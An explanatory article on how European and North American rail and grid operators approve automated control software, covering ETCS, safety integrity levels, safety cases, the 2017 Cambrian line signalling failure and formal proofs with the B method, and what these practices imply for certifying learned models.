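# How grid and rail operators certify automated control software, and what this teaches about learned agents

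## What the software controls and who approves it

Railways and electricity grids have used automatic control for decades. On a railway, programs set routes, authorise trains to move, brake them and increasingly drive them. On a grid, programs work out the state of the network, decide how much each power station produces and disconnect faulty equipment. A mistake can kill people or black out a region, so both industries have rules about who may put such a program into service, and on what evidence. Those rules were developed for software whose logic engineers wrote and could inspect. Developers now offer both industries models that learned their behaviour from data. How much of the old practice still works for such a model depends largely on its place in the chain of control.

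### From timetable to moving train

When a train is due to leave a platform, the traffic management system, which compares the timetable with where the trains are, requests a route to the next junction. The request goes to the interlocking, which moves points and clears signals only when the requested route is safe. It checks that the track is free, the points are correctly set and locked, and no conflicting route is set. If any check fails, the signal stays red. The interlocking makes the same checks whether a signaller or a program requested the route.

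Train protection then enforces the limit of the permission. Europe's standard system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Under the EU's current signalling rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), the trackside half of ETCS locates the train and sends it a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point, with a description of the track. The on-board half calculates a speed profile from that authority and the train's braking performance, tracks the distance travelled, and intervenes if the train exceeds the profile.

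Automatic train operation (ATO) controls the traction and the brakes. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from EUG, the association of European railways that use ETCS, sets out what it does. ATO receives a journey profile, with times and stopping points, and a segment profile, with data about the track. From these it calculates the most energy-efficient way to keep to time within the limits that ETCS allows. If it cannot keep to time, it sends an estimate to the trackside, which can reply with a new journey profile. If a driver is on board and the track data do not match the track the train encounters, ATO must disengage until it has consistent data.

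Under the specification, ATO is "not a safety critical system" and may drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing safe movement. For the hazard of exceeding the speed or distance limits given to ETCS, the European Commission tolerates one random failure per billion hours (about 114,000 years) on board and the same rate at the trackside. This target does not cover software mistakes, which railways handle with safety integrity levels. ATO has no such target of its own. In the regulation's list of requirements for each part, the clause on availability and reliability applies to ATO but the clause on safety does not, although every signalling subsystem must still go through the EU's general risk assessment.

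The driving software has the most complicated job but the least demanding safety requirements, because a simpler system supervises it. European designers want to keep this arrangement. *Traffic CS System Concept* (Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, still in progress, for the next generation of trackside control. It puts the execution of the traffic plan in one subsystem and trackside protection in another.

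The driver's remaining duties depend on the grade of automation (GoA). IEC (2014), the international standard for urban rail control, uses the same four grades as the main-line specification. Some engineers add a GoA0 for driving on sight with no automation.

| Grade | On board | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoA1 | Driver | The driver drives by hand under train protection, perhaps with advice on a display |
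| GoA2 | Driver | The train drives and stops itself; the driver starts it, checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over in trouble |
| GoA3 | Attendant | The train also departs by itself; the attendant has some tasks, such as the doors, and can take control in an emergency |
| GoA4 | Nobody competent to drive | The system does everything, including emergencies |

Metros have run without drivers (GoA4) for decades, Lille's since 1983, largely by keeping people and objects off the track. Ordinary railways have level crossings, and fallen trees or animals can block the line, so EU rules for main lines cover automatic train operation (ATO) only up to GoA2, where a driver still watches the track.

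Going beyond GoA2 means software must take over watching the track from the driver. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has drawn up a specification for GoA3 and GoA4 that adds one component to perceive what a driver would see and another to react as a driver would in an incident. Suppliers' prototypes have run on a pilot train on a Czech line. Moving to these grades is a bigger step than moving from GoA1 to GoA2, and not only technically. ETCS will stop a train that goes too fast or too far, but it has no information about a car stuck on a crossing, so no older safety system backs up the perception component if it misses the car.

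### Five minutes on a grid

A grid control room starts from measurements. Every few seconds, instruments across the network report voltages, power flows and the positions of switches to the energy management system. Some readings are late, some are missing and a few are wrong. The state estimator, a program within that system, therefore looks for the one set of voltages that best fits all the readings at once. The textbook method picks the state x that minimises

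J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what the instrument would show if x were the true state, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Accurate instruments thus count for more, and a reading that stays far from its calculated value is suspect. Other programs take the estimate and work out what would happen if any one line or generator failed.

The dispatch engine sets each generator's output at the lowest cost the grid's limits allow. In Australia's main electricity market, this one program controls dispatch and sets the price every five minutes (Katona, Nikitopoulos and Schlögl, 2023, *A price mechanism survey of the Australian National Electricity Market*).

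Five minutes is a long time on a grid. Demand drifts away from the forecast, clouds cross solar farms, and the mismatch shows up at once in the frequency, which should stay at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. Governors at individual power stations respond within seconds. A central program, automatic generation control, then sends small corrections every few seconds. In most of North America each control area works from its area control error which, leaving out a correction for metering mistakes, is

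ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each tenth of a hertz, written as a negative number. A negative result means the area is short of power, so the program raises generation.

Protective relays are faster still. A relay measures the current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a breaker when it detects signs of a short circuit, often within a tenth of a second and without a command from the control room. Some grids also have remedial action schemes, which are pre-programmed responses such as tripping a generator when a particular line is lost.

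No separate component in this chain acts like a railway interlocking, checking each dispatch instruction and refusing the dangerous ones. The grid's limits enter the dispatch calculation as constraints, so the same program both minimizes cost and enforces them. Relays are separate, but each protects a piece of equipment such as a transformer or a line, and an action that protects a line can harm the rest of the network.

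### A train can stop and a grid cannot

If an interlocking loses power or its processors produce conflicting results, the signals turn red and the trains stop. Engineers call this a fail-safe state, meaning a condition the system can always fall back to without danger. It makes the designer's job easier, because a designer who cannot foresee every fault can still arrange for most faults to end in a stop.

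Stopping a train also carries risk. Passengers stuck in a hot train climb out onto the track, and staff rely on spoken permissions and manual procedures to get traffic moving again. The European Commission recognises this. It defines availability in terms of failures that cause no hazard themselves but create degraded situations, and managing those situations could make the system less safe overall. But it lists the required time between failures that force staff to isolate train protection as an "open point", with no number. The contrast with the figure of one in a billion hours shows how much rail relies on stopping.

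A grid has nothing to match it. Generation must equal consumption, losses included, from one second to the next, and the only slack is whatever can respond immediately, starting with the energy in the spinning generators. When a power station drops out, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, S the total rating of the machines still running, and H the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that rating. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 50,000 megawatts of machines with an H of 4 seconds, and loses 1,000 megawatts. The frequency starts to fall by 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would be half a hertz low in under four seconds, which is roughly where North American grids begin to cut off customers automatically to save the rest.

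Switching off a whole grid causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. Hospitals go onto backup generators, water pumps stop, and restoring a large grid can take many hours or days. Disconnecting part of the grid is also risky. When a relay opens an overloaded line, the power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Several of the largest blackouts spread this way. Anyone who blocks a bad command on a grid needs a better one ready, because doing nothing also has consequences.

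### Products, installations, organisations and people

"Certified" can mean four different things, and the two industries lean on different ones.

Certifying a product means checking a device or program against a specification, regardless of where it will be used. In EU rail law, an on-board ETCS unit is such a product, and its certificate comes from a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has designated. Approving an installation means assessing the product where it will be used, such as a unit in a particular type of train or signalling on a particular line. This requires a second certificate and then an authorisation for the vehicle or the infrastructure.

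The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (2023) acknowledges that even successful certification cannot always prevent repeated failures when trains' on-board equipment is used with trackside equipment. It therefore requires compatibility checks, in a laboratory or on the track, which it describes as temporary.

An audit of an organisation checks whether it has sound procedures for maintenance, training and managing risk, and whether it follows them. A licence is given to an individual, such as a train driver.

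European rail uses all four, but the safety software itself gets the most scrutiny. The company must follow a prescribed risk process for ETCS. An accredited or officially recognised assessment body, independent of the developer, must judge whether the company followed the process correctly and whether the results make sense.

Regulation of the North American grid applies mostly to organisations and people. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which take effect in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. For example, a company that operates transmission lines must ensure that someone assesses the real-time condition of its network at least every 30 minutes. The standard does not name an approved program for doing this. Auditors later ask the company for logs, procedures and other evidence that it complied. The people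 at the control desk must pass an exam to earn a NERC credential. NERC also certifies some organisations before they take charge of part of the grid, and that review includes a look at their control-room tools. This is the closest the regime comes to approving software. Grid operators and vendors test their programs at length, but no equivalent of the railway's notified body has to certify a state estimator before it goes live.

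Some electricity markets have an independent party certify the dispatch engine, whose errors affect payments as well as power flows. Certification is easier when the mathematics is written down, because an outsider can then compare the program with the text. In Western Australia, the market operator, AEMO, has drafted the formulation of its dispatch algorithm as a formal market procedure, *WEM Procedure Dispatch Algorithm Formulation* (2024).

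In European rail signalling, an assessor would have to examine and approve a learned model before it could be installed. In a North American control room, the company could in principle install one without any outside approval of the software, and would be responsible for the results. This makes the model easier to install but leaves nearly all the technical judgement to the company.

### Learned agents and opacity

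A learned agent is a system that chooses actions with a model whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules written by engineers. The model is typically a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation. Engineers choose the training data, how to score the outputs and the size of the network.

Such a model is usually opaque, meaning that people cannot understand its inner workings well enough to predict or explain its decisions. Opacity differs from secrecy and complexity. A supplier may keep an interlocking's code secret, but an assessor under contract can read it and find the conditions that must hold for each route. A dispatch engine solves a problem far too large to do by hand, but its objective and constraints are written down, and a checker can test any answer against them. By contrast, an assessor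 can have every number in a neural network's file and still not know how the network will behave on a foggy morning unlike any in its training data. Some learned models are not opaque, such as a short decision tree fitted to data, which anyone can read.

A model's purpose matters as much as how it works. Some learned components are used for perception. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a German research project whose main example was obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. Such a detector is not an agent in the sense above, because it reports what is on the track and something else decides whether to brake. But if the train continues whenever the detector reports "clear", a missed obstacle does the same harm as a wrong decision.

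Other components advise human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations. A certified operator decides whether to act on each recommendation, so these tools fit a regime that certifies operators. How much protection the operator adds depends on whether they have the time and information to disagree.

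Some components act, meaning their output goes to the equipment with no person in between. A trained model that switched lines or set generator outputs by itself would be an example. A component that only advises and one that acts can contain identical models. Turning the first into the second may only require removing a confirmation button, so an approval that covers only the model would not cover the change.

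## How railway safety software is approved

European approval begins with a change to the railway, such as new signalling on a line or a camera that takes over part of the driver's job. The company making the change is the "proposer" under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). If the change affects safety and no national rule settles the matter, the proposer decides whether the change is significant. It considers how bad the worst credible failure would be, how new and complex the change is, whether staff could monitor it and step in, whether they could undo it, and what earlier small changes add up to. If it decides the change is not significant, it only has to keep a record of its reasons. A significant change needs a full risk assessment and an independent check. A learned model that helped to control trains would be hard to call insignificant,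 given its novelty alone, but the company making that first judgement would save money by calling it insignificant.

### From a hazard to a number

The proposer first lists the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, such as a train receiving a speed limit that is too high. For each hazard, a record names the safety measures and the organisation responsible for them. The proposer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), by France's rail safety authority, EPSF, describes three ways to do this. The proposer can follow a code of practice, usually a recognised standard. It can compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe in the same conditions. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly, from how often the hazard would occur and how much harm would follow. EPSF sees growing use of explicit estimates, because new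 technology often has no code of practice and no similar system to compare it with. A trained obstacle detector would be in that position.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added two design targets for explicit risk estimates. The target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a function's failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several. It is at most 10⁻⁷ if the failure could directly cause a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one. A proposer that meets the target does not have to reduce the risk further. It may use a looser target if it can show that doing so will maintain the country's existing level of safety.

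A thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the fleet would have one dangerous failure of the function every two years on average, compared with one every two hundred years at 10⁻⁹.

Engineers call the highest rate they will accept for a hazard its tolerable hazard rate. They divide it among the functions that could cause the hazard. The ETCS limits for on-board and trackside equipment, one failure per billion hours each, divide a total of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour per train in this way. Each function's share then determines its safety integrity level (SIL), using these bands:

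| Tolerable dangerous failures of the function, per hour | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ or more | Basic Integrity |

### Why software gets a grade instead of a failure rate

For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets its band. Electronic parts break at random, at rates that manufacturers can estimate from experience. Suppose two computers do the same calculation, each produces a dangerous output at a rate of λ per hour, and a comparator stops the train within T hours if they disagree. A dangerous output gets through only if the second computer fails in the same way before the comparator has acted on the first failure. If the two fail independently, that happens at a rate of at most about

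2 × λ² × T

If λ is 10⁻⁵ and T is one second, the result is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour, which is far below the target even though neither computer is especially reliable.

The calculation does not work for a mistake in the program. Both computers run the same code, so they make the same mistake at the same moment and the comparator detects no difference. The Commission defines such a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, so it happens as often as that combination arises on the railway. Developers cannot estimate this rate for the faults that remain, because they would have fixed any fault whose triggering combination they knew. Testing cannot measure it either, because a rate near one in a billion hours would take far too long to observe.

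CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, grades how people develop railway safety software. Its standard EN 50126 covers the overall process of specifying and demonstrating safety, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety cases, and EN 50716 covers software. EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced the older EN 50128 and set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. Its introduction states that there is no known way to show that safety software of any real complexity is free of mistakes, especially in its specification and design. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets a specification, but the specification may be wrong.

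EN 50716 gives tables of techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must either use an approved combination from the table or record why the alternative is adequate. SIL 1 and SIL 2 share one set of required techniques, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 share another, so two functions whose tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of ten can need identical software methods. The link between a software SIL and a failure rate is an engineering convention, since nobody has measured that a SIL 4 process produces programs that fail once in a billion hours.

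Much of the process consists of documenting how each requirement leads to code and tests. Engineers write system requirements, derive software requirements from them, then design the architecture, then each component, and finally write the code. Every document must contain all the applicable requirements of the one before it and contradict none of them. Testing then proceeds from single components to the whole system, with the expected results written down beforehand. A test report must state how much the tests covered. An assessor can pick one requirement, such as never sending a train past a set of unlocked points, and follow it to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. The assessor can also start from a line of code and trace it back to the requirement it serves.

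CENELEC also bars anyone who writes the software's requirements, design or code from verifying or validating it. The validator, who agrees or refuses to release the software, cannot be the project manager and, at SIL 3 and SIL 4, cannot report to the project manager. CENELEC requires this separation because people in separate roles are less likely to share a misconception, and because people who judge safety should be free of pressure from bosses and commercial interests. From SIL 1 upwards, the project must also have an assessor from outside its team, who may still work for an organisationally separate part of the supplier.

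### Three layers of safety case

All this evidence goes into a safety case. EN 50129 has long divided it into a system definition, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical report on why the design is safe, references to other safety cases, and a conclusion. The current edition is CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), approved on 20 April 2026. It updates the requirements for safety qualification tests, engineers' tools and cybersecurity. It also adds Basic Integrity to the tables of techniques and moves much of the text on the technical report into a table, but the route to approval stays the same. National standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. According to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), the Estonian standards body's page for the previous edition, compliance with that edition still counts under EU rail law until the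 EU's Official Journal publishes the change.

Safety cases come in three layers. A generic product safety case covers a reusable product, such as a signalling computer, wherever it is installed. A generic application safety case covers a set of products combined for one type of use, such as radio-based signalling on rural lines. A specific application safety case covers one site, with separate parts for the design and for what the installers built. The layers save a lot of work because an assessor in one country can accept a product case from another. CENELEC intends this cross-acceptance only for the two generic layers.

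Reusing a safety case depends on passing its conditions from one layer to the next. For example, the product case might state that the computer is safe only if another device checks its output within half a second. The application case must then show that such a device exists, and the site case must show that it was installed. If a later case omits a condition, each layer can look sound by itself even though the whole system is unsafe.

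The independent assessment body, which the proposer usually chooses, then reports on how the proposer managed the risks. Authorisation comes last, after this report and the notified body's certificate, and covers the whole vehicle or fixed installation. As EPSF points out, a component that contains a trained model could not get its own authorisation.

### The American safety plan

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) certifies positive train control, the American form of train protection. Congress made it compulsory on many main lines after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. Part 236 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through points left in the wrong position.

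Each railroad submits a safety plan with a hazard log, a risk assessment, an analysis of how the design deals with each hazard, and evidence of verification and validation. A European assessor would find the content familiar, and an appendix lists older editions of the CENELEC standards among those the FRA accepts. The FRA can also give a design a type approval that other railroads may reuse, but certification covers only one railroad's system.

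In Europe, a significant change always needs an independent assessment, while in the United States the government agency itself reviews the plan and requires an outside assessment only when it thinks one is necessary.

The American rules also set different targets. An overlay, meaning a system added on top of existing signalling, must remove at least 80 percent of the risk of the accidents it is meant to prevent if it does not itself follow fail-safe design principles. A fail-safe overlay must instead be shown to follow a list of safety design principles. The 80 percent target is far less strict than one failure in a billion hours, but the existing signalling remains in place beneath the overlay. For comparative risk assessments, the American rules also call for an average time between hazardous events for each computerised component, covering hardware and software together, whereas CENELEC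 does not assign such a figure to software. In practice, the American figure rests partly on the same kind of evidence that CENELEC uses, since the rules also call for a development process that finds and corrects software defects.

A target of 80 percent less risk makes sense even for a system whose workings nobody can read, because it concerns results. But the railroad would still have to explain in the plan how the design deals with each hazard.

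### The Cambrian line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales were Britain's pilot for ETCS without lineside signals. On 20 October 2017, a train there approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, despite a temporary limit of 30 km/h meant to give people at the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

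The trouble began just after 23:00 the evening before, when the radio block centre, the computer that sends movement authorities to trains, restarted itself. Its programmers had designed it to restart in situations they had not foreseen, and this happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits but not the permanent ones, so another computer, GEST, had to send the temporary limits again. This time GEST failed to send them because one of the parallel tasks in its program had stopped, probably due to a corrupted database entry.

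The same task also sent information from the radio block centre to the signallers' screen. After the task stopped, the screen kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as loaded. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their procedure required, and everything matched. The software should have blocked the button for resuming service, but the fault had enabled it. The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting a problem. The driver of the fourth train reported one after passing through the restriction.

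The signallers' check was part of the safety argument. Managing speed limits had to meet SIL 4 and GEST had been built only to SIL 2, so the designers at the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference. The logic can be put as

combined rate = rate of failed uploads × chance that the check misses a failed upload

Suppose an upload fails once in a million hours and an independent check misses one failure in a thousand. Undetected failures would then occur once in a billion hours. But if the fault that stops the upload also freezes the screen, the check misses every such failure, and the rate rises to one in a million hours.

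RAIB traced how this weakness got through each stage of the process:

- Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated that the screen had to get its data by a separate path. The team in Spain that wrote the software probably never knew. One of three relevant system requirements also had no counterpart in the software requirements.
- The hazard analysis did consider that the screen might be wrong, and produced a safety requirement that it always match the data in the radio block centre. The analysts did not notice that one task served both the upload and the screen.
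- The project's records linked that safety requirement to a validation test, number 27. Nothing in the test could have shown whether the software met it.
- GEST had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo relied on work for a French high-speed line whose design was still unfinished. The French project later moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory, for operational reasons, and so happened to remove the weakness there.

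The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no independent assessment of the French version of GEST. It closed the observation after Ansaldo sent it a review by the French railway, SNCF. Network Rail, the client, also accepted the safety case, and RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to examine the requirements closely enough. The notified body did not have to examine GEST in detail because the EU specifications did not cover it. Hitachi, which now owns Ansaldo, told RAIB that a product safety case would have been impossible for something built on commercial hardware and software, and that the application safety case contained the analysis. RAIB did not accept this as an adequate substitute.

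The case suggests that a complete set of documents does not make a system safe. Nobody had written down the most important requirement, so the project could trace every written requirement without finding the gap. But RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw, so the incident was partly a failure to follow the regime. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, drew the wider lesson that it can be hard to understand fully how systems assembled from "black boxes" might fail, especially when the boxes are bought off the shelf or taken from another use.

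At first, staff at the control centre re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent a test train to check them. They later replaced this with a second restart, a check against a separate data log, and a daily check that trains were receiving the restrictions. In March 2019 Hitachi removed the cause of that type of restart. It then changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory, and Network Rail has used the new version since May 2022. The assessor revised its methods, and the industry body RSSB wrote a standard to help railways apply the CENELEC standards.

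*RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, explains why the regulator accepted the repair. Engineers ran tests to confirm that the 2017 failure could no longer happen, but testing "did not form a significant part" of the claim that the new software was sound. That claim rested on an independent body's assessment that the software complied with the CENELEC standards. After the process failed, the remedy was therefore a better design approved through the same kind of process.

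### What a trained model can and cannot supply

Hazard analysis works for a trained model much as it does for ordinary software, because it starts from what the system does, so an analyst can do it without knowing anything about the network inside. EPSF gives the example of an obstacle detector that reports clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for the solid obstacles but speeds up for smoke, because stopping beside a fire could be worse. Mistaking a tree for a rock therefore changes nothing, but if the detector mistakes a person for clear track, or a rock for smoke, people may die.

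One team can also train the model while another collects the validation images and sets the pass mark. The validators need their own images because the developers' images would leave out the same cases in validation as in training. Developers can document the network's architecture, training data, training method and hardware. EPSF also expects them to stop the model learning once it enters service and to record its inputs, so that investigators can replay an incident. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model's internal workings.

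Tracing each requirement to code is harder when the software is a neural network. For example, a detector might be required to report any person on the track within 300 metres. In a conventional program, an identifiable part of the code would implement that requirement. A neural network's code only multiplies and adds, and the same code could run a network that recognises cats. The detector's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, and nobody can identify which of them implement the requirement.

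Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In many networks, a single image runs through nearly every line of the code, so coverage is close to its maximum after one test. Developers can still link a requirement to training images and to tests, but that link is much weaker than one to code that a reviewer can read. A link to a test can be weak evidence that a requirement is met, as Test 27 on the Cambrian project shows.

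A trained model's errors are systematic, since a frozen network normally makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same image. By CENELEC's reasoning, the model should therefore be graded on how people developed it, but much of the grading depends on the steps that no longer work. EPSF instead asks developers to show that the probability of dangerous wrong outputs stays below a set limit under stated conditions. The standards don't require this kind of measurement for ordinary code. EPSF leaves open how many tests that would take and how anyone could show that the training data represent the real railway. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), which describes a draft amendment to EN 50716, likewise cites a lack of mature standards for verifying such models.

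EPSF offered its note as a first contribution to a debate and said that it had no expertise in machine learning. The note's detailed requirements cover only models that perceive something or advise a person. They exclude models that make the safety decision themselves, as a learned agent would, because those models need more study.

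## Proving that an interlocking or train controller is correct

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a program might face, including those that tests miss. EN 50716 now highly recommends formal methods, which include such proofs, at every SIL. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that at SIL 1 and SIL 2, the standard's predecessor only recommended them. A junction small enough to check by hand shows how a proof works.

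### A junction with two routes

Two platform tracks, A and B, merge into one line over a single set of points. Each track has a signal. The interlocking keeps four facts: the colour of each signal, which track the points are set for, and whether the section of track containing the points is free. At the start both signals are red and the section is free. After that, only five kinds of step can happen:

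| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear signal A | Points set for A, section free | Signal A turns green |
| Clear signal B | Points set for B, section free | Signal B turns green |
| Move the points | Both signals red, section free | Points change to the other track |
| Train enters | A signal is green | Both signals turn red, section occupied |
| Train leaves | Section occupied | Section free |

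The safety property is that a green signal always means correctly set points and a free section. In logic, with a and b standing for "signal A is green" and "signal B is green", and p for the position of the points, it reads

(a ⇒ p = A ∧ free) ∧ (b ⇒ p = B ∧ free)

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The two signals are therefore never green together, because the points cannot be set for both tracks.

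A property is an invariant if it is true at the start and every step preserves it. At the start both signals are red, so neither "if" applies. The other checks go step by step:

- Clearing signal A requires exactly what the first half of the property demands. The points are set for A, so signal B cannot have been green before, and this step does not change it. Clearing signal B works the same way.
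- The points move only when both signals are red, so again neither "if" applies.
- A train entering turns both signals red.
- When a train leaves, the section was occupied, so both signals were already red, and they stay red.

Therefore, no sequence of steps, however long, can lead to an unsafe state. The four facts have 16 combinations, and the property allows six of them. A station with several hundred such facts has more combinations than any computer could list, but the argument still works because it requires checking only one step at a time.

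If we delete the condition that stops the points from moving while signal A is green, the check for moving the points fails, and the interlocking can reach an unsafe state in three permitted steps. With the points set for A, it clears signal A. It then moves the points to B. Because the points are now set for B and the section is free, it clears signal B as well, and two trains have permission to enter the same piece of track.

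Engineers can reuse one general safety condition across stations. In the worked example in *Why does it fail?* (2026), they combine this condition with a description of one track layout and check the result against a model of that layout's interlocking. RATP, the Paris transport operator, has used automatic checking of this kind for its computerised interlockings since about 2009. The checking program searches the possible behaviours for a violation and reports any it finds.

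### From specification to code

In the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed in the 1980s, engineers build the proof alongside the program. They begin with an abstract specification containing variables, an invariant and operations. They can define an operation by what must be true afterwards, without specifying how to achieve it. For the junction, an operation might be "choose any signal colours that satisfy the invariant".

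Refinement then adds detail. The next version might clear the signal for whichever train has waited longest. After one or more such steps, the engineers have a version written in a restricted language of ordinary assignments and loops, and a translator turns that version into Ada or C.

At each level a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that someone has to prove. For an operation allowed under condition G, with invariant I, the basic obligation is

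I before ∧ G before ⇒ I after

The checks on the junction's five steps were obligations of this form. Refinement adds another form, which requires that the detailed version produce only results the abstract version allowed. Once the engineers have proved every obligation, whatever they proved about the specification also holds for the final version.

A theorem prover handles most proof obligations by itself, and people guide it through the rest. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, describe a typical train protection program with 23,000 obligations, 83 percent of which the prover proved alone. The engineers also gave it 3,000 extra mathematical rules. They had to prove 15 percent of these by hand, and a false rule could have let the prover accept a false result.

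### SACEM and line 14

RATP adopted the B method after doubts arose about the safety of SACEM, the computerised train protection for the RER A line across Paris. SACEM had more than 60,000 lines of code and had been in development since 1977. Before it entered service in 1989, RATP had the finished code modelled mathematically, with Abrial's help, in Z, a notation older than B. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, a set of slides by Bonvoisin, an RATP safety manager, reports that this work exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected, but gives no details of them. The development process had been rigorous by the standards of the time, so the result is a good argument for proof, although it rests on one short account.

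The supplier Matra used B from the start for line 14, a driverless metro that opened in October 1998. Lecomte (2007) reports in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the project had over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of generated Ada. He says that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in testing or in service, and that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

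Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000 lines of Ada instead. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000), an earlier paper from RATP's validation team, probably explains the difference, since its figure of 150,000 covers both code and data. The team also counted about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, all proved. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), a mailing-list post that cites Abrial, reports that about 8 percent of the proofs needed human guidance, which took 7.1 person-months. For the later and larger shuttle at Roissy airport, the figures were 3.3 percent and 4.6 person-months.

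The claim of no bugs comes from ClearSy, the company that develops the main B tool. But RATP's own validation, which ran in parallel with development, found 110 anomalies in the safety software across three versions. Both accounts can be true if all the anomalies came before the final proof, but Boulanger and Gallardo don't date them.

RATP's validators also raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications. These may matter more, since proof does not correct a faulty specification. The validators worked separately from Matra, built their own model of each function and ran more than 5,000 tests. Proof therefore replaced only some of the testing, even on the project that established the B method's reputation.

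The method has spread widely in metros. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that one signalling system developed with B runs on more than 100 lines. It also cites a European project's forecast that formal methods in rail would save about five times what they cost.

### Proving the site data

A controller that has been proved correct still depends on correct data about where the signals, points and slopes are. If its data place a set of points 100 metres too far along the line, it will brake too late even though its calculations are correct. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS passed through points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators later recommended using testing and formal proof tools when assessing ETCS data.

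*Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) explains that the data for line 14 were hard to prove correct because the prover was designed for general reasoning and handled large tables of values poorly. RATP's validators instead reversed the process that generated the data. They reconstructed the track description from the data in the software, compared it with the original, and found many errors.

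Later projects separated data from code so that moving a signal did not require recompiling the program. At first people checked the data by hand, which could take more than six months for 100,000 items. Engineers then began writing the rules in B's mathematical language and giving them to a solver. For example, one rule requires two track beacons in the same group to be at least five metres apart. Because the data are finite and fixed, the solver can check every pair and list the ones that break the rule. On a project in San Juan, the check took 17 minutes and found four false statements. Alstom's version checks up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells in about ten minutes.

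Such checks find contradictions in the data, but they cannot reveal that a surveyor measured the wrong signal. They also cover only the rules for which someone has written a check. Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from the ETCS specifications and found that they could check just 43 from a model of the track. The others depend on things like how messages are encoded or how the train behaves. By mid-2026 they had written checks for 22 of the 43.

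### What a proof takes for granted

The toy junction shows how a specification can have a gap. Its points may move only when the section is free. If we delete that condition, every check still succeeds and the proof is still valid, because the invariant covers only green signals and both signals are red while a train is on the points. But the interlocking can now move the points under the train and derail it.

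Proofs also assume that the computer executes the program correctly. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues stress that software developed with B cannot reach SIL 4 by itself, because the safety argument must also cover hardware failures.

A proof's assumptions about the controller's surroundings need separate evidence. ClearSy used B to develop a controller for platform doors on Paris's line 13. The controller had to recognise from trackside sensors that a train had stopped and opened its doors. The B model assumed that the sensors worked normally, so the proof covered the controller's logic but not the sensors. A separate team estimated how often disturbances would cause false readings, then checked the estimates during an eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains.

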